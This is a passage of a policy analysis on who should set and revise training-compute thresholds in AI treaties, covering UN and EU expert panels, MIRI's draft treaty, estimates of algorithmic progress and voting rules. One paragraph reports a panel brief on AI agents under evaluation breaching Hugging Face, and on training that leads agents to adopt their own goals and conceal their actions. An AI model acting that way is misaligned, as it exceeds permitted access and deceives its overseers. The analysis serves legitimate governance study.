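Members also have some legal protection against their home states. According to the panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), they are UN experts on mission, the status that the International Court of Justice upheld for Mazilu and Cumaraswamy. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or any other source. But the resolution provides no pay, so members still depend on their employers, a few of which are close to governments. Qinghua Lu, for example, works at CSIRO, Australia's national research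 agency.

### Members who work for AI companies

According to Oweke, nearly all the governments that negotiated the resolution wanted to keep large technology companies from influencing the panel. He doubts this is possible, because four of the forty members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, according to the member list.

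Under the nationality rule, these four count as an Ethiopian, a Frenchwoman, a German and an Italian. The panel's two American members both work at universities. Another four members who are not American work mainly at American universities, so at least a quarter of the panel works for American employers. The limit of two members per nationality does not restrict how many work for employers from the same country.

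The limit on affiliations does not help much either, because it applies to each employer separately. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum, but eight people from four AI companies could all serve. Even if those companies were competitors, the eight would share an interest in a high compute threshold.

A German who works for Meta depends on Meta for a living and probably has little to fear from the German government. Livelihood therefore seems the most important of the five channels of pressure here, and the employer controls it. Ties to companies can also make a member more useful. Few people outside the largest developers have trained the most advanced models, and a panel without that experience might misjudge how much computation a given result requires.

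The panel's first report shows how hard it is to keep members away from their employers' business. It uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of AI's benefits, and also mentions Meta's Llama models and Sberbank's GigaChat. These references are not evidence of favoritism, since a serious survey could hardly leave out AlphaFold. But recusal as the shelf commission practices it would be difficult to apply to a report on the whole industry.

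### What the panel has published

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each assessment. Advisers on a threshold that changes every year or two would have to work at closer to the AI panel's speed. In its report, the panel warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because clear evidence about a risk may arrive too late to be useful. It also cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%.

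The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said findings needed broad scientific consensus to go into the report. The report notes that no member has to endorse every point. As on the Human Rights Committee, seeking consensus can keep out one member's bias, but it can also hide useful disagreement. If thirty members thought a dangerous capability required 10²⁴ FLOP and ten thought 10²³ was enough, a government would want to know that ten members held the lower estimate.

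Tucker, Dignum and colleagues make a similar complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They want the panel to present competing views and to explain how it decides when members disagree. They also object that it has not published members' declarations of interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts when they apply and to update their disclosures after appointment, but it does not require the disclosures to be published. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

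The critique also covers the panel's funding. The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled funding and a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal. They stress that they found no evidence of capture. They disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and their publisher notes that it has also received Omidyar money.

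No appointment rule would end these panels' reliance on evidence from developers. The report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet many of its own claims about what AI can do rest on evidence from developers or people close to them. The FAO/WHO committee had the same problem with the manufacturer's data on ractopamine.

The critics asked whether governments might filter the panel's reports, as they do at the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The *FAQ* rules out UN review or approval of the panel's findings. The UN secretariat supplies drafting staff, but they answer to the panel on matters of substance.

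In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The finding was unwelcome to the industry, and the panel members who work for companies evidently did not prevent it. But none of the forty members lists OpenAI as an employer, and those who work for its competitors had less reason to protect it.

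The argument over independence continued after the brief. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's investor is usually weaker than a salary from the company, and a conflict of interest does not prove that anybody softened a finding. Still, such an allegation is easier to answer when declarations of interest are already public.

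Outsiders also find it hard to tell an employer's view from a scientist's. At an event on the day of the brief, a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. Barral, the Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her answer suited her employer, but Ressa and the other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also criticized the tone of the debate, and neither works for an AI company.

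### The European Union's panel and its threshold

The European Union's AI Act already sets a compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's stricter rules start.

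The Act also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where ministers represent their governments, objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Instructed delegates can therefore block a new threshold but not substitute one of their own. This arrangement is close to Majone's remedy for distrust between governments.

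The European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it. The call for applications lists advice on classifying models with systemic risk among the panel's tasks (European Commission, 2025). Experts apply as individuals. The implementing regulation limits the panel to sixty members and allows candidates to attach a statement from a national authority vouching for their expertise (European Commission, 2025). The AI Act requires the Commission to ensure fair representation of regions and of men and women, and forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

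The EU is much stricter than the UN about industry ties. The European Commission (2025) expects its experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the AI Act requires them to declare their interests publicly. The four employees of American companies on the UN panel could hardly serve on the EU panel without leaving their jobs, and neither could Neznamov, whose bank develops GigaChat. The drawback is that the EU panel cannot include people who currently build the models it advises on. A strict reading might also exclude the many professors who run small AI firms.

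Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert can concern a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it may investigate and apply the stricter rules to that model without changing the threshold for all the others. This is useful when more efficient algorithms let a smaller training run produce a dangerous system.

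It is unclear whether the panel has advised on the 10²⁵ figure. Its task of advising on classification seems to cover it, but the Commission has the power to amend the number. The panel doesn't fully control its own procedure either. According to the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), members adopt their rules, including those on voting, by simple majority, but only on a proposal by the panel's secretariat and with its agreement. By contrast, the UN panel's founding resolution contains no rules of procedure, so its members had to work out their own while writing their first report.

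### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report keeps its writers separate from the people countries nominate. It grew out of a summit in November 2023, after which the United Kingdom commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

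A writing group drafts the text. The secretariat recruits the writers and advises on whom to choose, but the Chair makes the final decision under the procedures published by the UK government. The Chair therefore decides how many writers have ties to AI companies. The countries are represented on a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which the secretariat forms with them. The panel comments on drafts, and the secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the changes. When people disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus.

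The advisory panel's members cannot veto the text. According to the January 2025 edition, the independent experts who wrote it, led by the Chair, had full discretion over its content. Governments can learn early what the report will contain and argue against it, but they cannot approve it line by line as they do at the IPCC. This saves time and protects the findings. It also means no government has accepted them, so a government that dislikes the report can ignore it more easily than a summary its own delegates approved.

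The arrangement depends heavily on Bengio, whom one government chose and who is now also co-chair of the UN panel. If the two bodies reach the same conclusion about AI risk, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the research interests of some of the UN panel's most prominent members influenced its report's emphasis on advanced models and catastrophic risk. They do not question those members' integrity. Scientists naturally think their own subject is important, and rules against instructions and company money cannot remove that bias.

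### Channels between governments

Governments also discuss AI through officials. Several have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. The founders included the United States but not China. The institutes' staff work for governments rather than in a personal capacity, even when their work is scientific.

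But their position differs from that of a delegate who has to defend a negotiating line. When two institutes run the same test on the same model, each can check the other's result, which leaves less room for a national position. A government probably has more influence over which models its institute tests and which results it publishes. In its July report, the UN panel described the network and similar forums as useful but partial and ad hoc.

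The UN's forum for governments is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also take part. The UN panel presents its annual report there, and the next session is in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Dialogue cannot regulate, and some governments want to go further. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI on the day the panel published its brief.

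In the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026, officials speak for their governments. The United States had voted against the UN panel's members seven months earlier, but it evidently did not object to all international discussion of AI. By the panel's figures, the two countries have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them could limit most of the world's biggest training runs.

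The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members, but none of them can commit a government to anything. Officials in the bilateral dialogue could, if their governments instructed them to. But they could also present a bargaining position as a technical limit, as the Europeans may have done over aircraft emissions, and there might be no independent expert present to question it.

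## What this implies for reviewers of compute thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would leave revising its compute thresholds to two governments and the officials they appoint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the text in fifteen articles with commentary. The treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that predate it. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, governs the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General tracks chips, oversees training runs and proposes changes to the thresholds.

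### How the draft would change the number

Each Council member can veto a new threshold proposed by the Director-General. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either government can refuse approval. The articles contain no rule against reissuing the same emergency change on the thirty-first day, so a determined Director-General might try to extend it that way.

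Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus makes the treaty resilient to short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. That is true of proposals to raise them. But better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models under the same threshold each year, so a government that wants such models only has to veto each proposed reduction.

On the commentary's assumptions, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousand would take less than twelve days. A developer could therefore start a training run when an emergency cut to the compute threshold lapsed and finish it within two weeks.

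Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. If the United States vetoed a cut to the threshold, the inspectors would be the only remaining check on the runs that the cut would have banned. A Chinese inspector could still refuse such runs in the United States, and an American inspector could refuse them in China. The dispute over the threshold would then become a series of disputes over individual runs, between officials who openly represent the two rivals.

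None of the fifteen articles requires the Director-General, the technical staff or the inspectors to be independent, or forbids them to take instructions. This makes sense for the inspectors, who represent their governments, but it is a surprising gap for the staff, since the Chicago Convention forbade ICAO's staff to take outside instructions back in 1944. Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes, so they may not have got to this.

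Still, the rest of the design relies little on neutral staff. Every party sends a representative, presumably acting on instructions, to the division of the technical body that decides which AI research to prohibit. The body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China for their own analysts to check. Rivals have monitored each other this way under arms control treaties. The approach suits questions that an inspection can settle, such as how many chips a building holds, but no inspection can settle how fast algorithms are improving.

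The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither government alone can recall the Director-General, but either can deny a second term, as the United States did to Chang at the WTO. A Director-General who wants a second term would hesitate to propose a cut that either government dislikes.

### Two other proposals

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and states would pause a model's development if the risk proved unacceptable. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count the computation. The reviewers would therefore work for governments, much like the experts on the Stockholm committee, but without a deciding body above them. The recommendations include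 no voting rule for institutes that disagree and nothing to protect an institute's scientists from their own ministry.

Scholefield and colleagues also survey earlier proposals. Miotti and Wasil would have the states parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which would leave the decision to delegates. Heim and Koessler want revisions as often as every couple of months, which is probably too fast for a conference of states. The starting thresholds in the survey range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, although the rules that would apply above them differ. Disputes over the rate of algorithmic progress are small by comparison. A government that wanted a permissive treaty would gain most by negotiating a high starting threshold, before any reviewer was appointed.

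In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a five-year agreement to limit computation. A new organization, whose membership Finke does not specify, would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not accept the conditions, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke considers leaving the decision to a council of experts and gives reasons why states might refuse. They may weigh risks such as mass unemployment and an AI escaping human control differently from the council. They may also all be more cautious than the experts, or all less cautious. In either case, they would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to sign. One alternative is to ask the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of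 problems that the parties chose in advance. Outsiders can check the answers more easily, which makes them harder to distort. But Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the condition regardless of its purpose, and warns that others may spend resources on keeping the limit even after AI development has become safe.

A deadlock helps those who want weaker limits under both MIRI's draft and Finke's plan. Under MIRI's draft, the old threshold stays in force but becomes less effective every year. Under Finke's plan, even extending the limit requires agreement, so a deadlock apparently ends it. The methyl bromide rules favored the opposite side in a deadlock, because the ban applied unless the parties agreed on an exemption.

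### How fast the threshold would have to fall

Suppose that a capability takes T₀ FLOP today and that the computation needed for it falls by a factor g every year. After t years the same capability takes T₀ divided by g, t times over. A threshold that is meant to keep the capability out of reach has to fall at the same rate:

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

The table applies this to the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long it takes until the capability needs less than 10²² FLOP, below which nobody has to report a run.

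| Yearly gain g | Threshold after one year | After two years | Years until below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

All four values of g have some support. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI cites. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gives a g of about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study, so a g of 6 is at the top of its range.

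The two higher figures come from MIRI's 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation that later developers need to match a capability somebody has already reached, and a threshold has to keep up with that fall. Besides the 60× in its title, the post gives 16× as the median of its fitted trends. Its author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

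In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader argued that the result was an overestimate because developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests, test questions leak into the training data, and newer models are more likely to have been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The author accepted some of these limits but replied that better training methods are what algorithmic progress consists of. This matters for a treaty because a model that reasons at length uses more computation when it runs, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

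Newer work has not narrowed the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but it rates this method as quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) estimates 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This is only indirect evidence about training, because it is based on the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60.

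Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A formula with a steady g would not account for such a jump until the reviewers noticed it.

The past rate may also not apply under a treaty. Some innovations save more computation in larger training runs, and the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such innovations, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This conclusion rests partly on extrapolation. If it is right, the apparent gain would have been much smaller without the growth in computation, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*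 explains. A cap on computation would then lower g, as would the draft's restrictions on research.

The reviewers would therefore have to estimate a rate for conditions that have never existed. A reviewer who honestly expected slow progress and one whose government wanted a high limit would both cite this argument for a g of 3, and their positions would look the same in the minutes of the meeting.

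### What four votes can do

An invented example shows how little pressure it might take. Twenty-one reviewers each report an estimate of g. Seven believe it is 3, seven believe 6 and seven believe 16. If the treaty uses the median (the eleventh value in order of size), g is 6 and next year's limit is 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Now some of the reviewers who believe 16 report 3 because their governments told them to.

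The treaty could instead use the geometric mean, the 21st root of all the estimates multiplied together, which suits a quantity that compounds.

| Reviewers who report 3 instead of 16 | Median | Resulting limit | Geometric mean | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 6.6 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Three | 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Four | 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.8 | 2.1 × 10²³ |

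Three false reports do not change the median, but a fourth halves it and doubles the permitted computation. The jump is so large because nobody in the example believes the value is between 3 and 6. On a real panel, the estimates would probably be more spread out, and the median would change gradually as false reports were added.

Every false report moves the geometric mean, but four of them raise the limit by only 38%. Its weakness is that it rewards exaggeration. A single reviewer who believed 16 but reported 1, meaning no progress, would lower the mean from 6.6 to 5.8 but would not move the median.

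Unanimity is the easiest rule to abuse. If all 21 reviewers have to agree on a cut, one of them can keep the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit the honest median would give. The draft's Executive Council works this way, except that its members are governments and can block openly.

This can happen without anyone lying. A government that nominates someone who already believes the figure is 3, rather than someone who believes it is 16, gets the same result, and the reviewer can defend the number with published research. The error also compounds, so if the panel uses 3 for two years while the true figure is 6, the limit ends up four times too high.

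Article XIII of the draft lets the technical body test models that developers train within the limits, so the body would gradually learn what a given amount of computation can achieve. If reviewers had sealed their estimates beforehand, the staff could check them against the results and detect some bias towards a country or company. With only one estimate per reviewer per year, it would take a long time to distinguish bias from bad luck. Asking each reviewer for several forecasts, on different tests and sizes of model, would make this faster.

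### Rules for the reviewers

The treaty could use an open call for candidates, like the one for the UN's AI panel, but with a stricter limit per country. It took four votes to move the median in the example, so the limit might be three seats for a country's nationals and the employees of its institutions combined. That would not help if two governments wanted the same outcome, and the United States and China might both want a higher compute threshold. The pool of candidates is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work.

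Paying twenty-one reviewers full-time salaries would cost about 4.2 million dollars a year at the rate used earlier for the continental shelf commission. MIRI estimates that one training run at the 10²⁴ limit costs around a million dollars, so the whole panel would cost about as much each year as four such runs. Salaried reviewers could still own shares in AI companies, so the treaty would have to require them to sell those shares. Under the draft, the Council's members also fund the budget, so the United States and China would jointly control the money.

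The European Court of Human Rights offers the best evidence for a single non-renewable term, but its nine-year term would be too long for reviewers of compute thresholds. Someone who left AI research nine years ago might not understand the methods whose progress they have to estimate. With a single term of three or four years, reviewers' knowledge would be more current, but they would start looking for their next job sooner, and the likely employers are the companies they regulate. The treaty could pay reviewers for a year or two after they leave, on condition that they do not work for those companies.

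The general threshold affects every large developer, and most of them are in the United States and China, which also supply many of the experts. A recusal rule that excluded everyone whose home state has an interest would remove the Americans and the Chinese from every meeting. It would probably have to remove others too, since countries that make chips or lag behind in AI also have something to gain or lose.

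Recusal could still work for the draft's exceptions. The technical body may allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, subject to a veto by either government. A reviewer with ties to the applicant's country or company could step aside from that one decision. These exceptions need watching, because a government that gets enough of them has no reason to argue about g. The list of approved training methods needs watching for the same reason, since the technical body can also change it.

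The panel could publish all 21 numbers from a vote without names and add the names after the reviewers' terms end, so that ministries could not immediately check who had obeyed. Colleagues would guess some of the names, and a government could still punish a reviewer later. A ban on instructing reviewers would help more than usual here, because the draft protects officials who report violations and offers them asylum. As the text stands, a government that told a reviewer what number to submit would probably not violate it, so the reviewer would have nothing to report.

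The technical staff would see the code and data of every declared run above 10²² FLOP, under supervision. They would not necessarily see what intelligence agencies know about secret research, because the draft encourages but does not require governments to help detect dangerous work in countries outside the treaty. An American or Chinese representative could mention such intelligence when it supported a preferred number and withhold it otherwise, and reviewers from other countries would have no way to check. Company data on algorithmic gains raises the same problem, but the staff could reduce it by running their own training experiments with the approved methods.

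### Three ways to divide the work

A treaty could let independent experts set the threshold. At best, they would revise it every few months based on the evidence, and neither rival would have to trust the other's officials, which is Majone's argument for giving discretion to an outside body. This arrangement is most likely to fail when governments are setting up the treaty or leaving it. Governments that cannot override the experts would fight over who gets a seat or refuse to sign, as Finke expects. The draft would also let them withdraw on twelve months' notice, though they would have to give up their large chip clusters.

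The experts could also be wrong in the other direction. If they assumed 16 when the true figure was 3, next year's limit would be about a fifth of what it needed to be. Useful research would stop for no benefit, and nobody could vote the experts out.

If independent experts only advise delegates, governments keep the final word, but to overrule the experts they have to reject a published number in public. At best, this would work as it did for methyl bromide, where the United States accepted cuts to its requests. But the United States did so because it needed an agreement. Under a fixed threshold, a government that wants more computation doesn't need an agreement, so it can veto the cut despite the experts' report.

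Changing the default would fix much of this. The experts' number could take effect unless both the United States and China rejected it. Neither country is likely to give up its veto completely, but they might accept a narrower version in which the threshold falls by a factor of at least 3 every year. The experts could raise that factor to as much as, say, 16, and anything outside that range would need the Council's consent. If the treaty slowed progress, the minimum factor of 3 could turn out too high, and the Council would have to agree to relax it. Since the treaty's purpose is caution, it is better for the threshold to fall too fast than too slowly.

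Having staff advise delegates comes closest to MIRI's draft, except for the Director-General's thirty days. Governments are likely to enforce a number they agreed on themselves, and these two governments have most of the world's largest AI supercomputers. They can also bring secret intelligence and settle the threshold together with inspections and chip sales. But the number could then become something to trade, like the date in the aircraft emissions standard, and a low g would be an easy concession because its drawbacks appear only later. The staff would see which proposals survived, and a Director-General who believed the figure was 16 but expected a veto and hoped for a second term might well propose 6.
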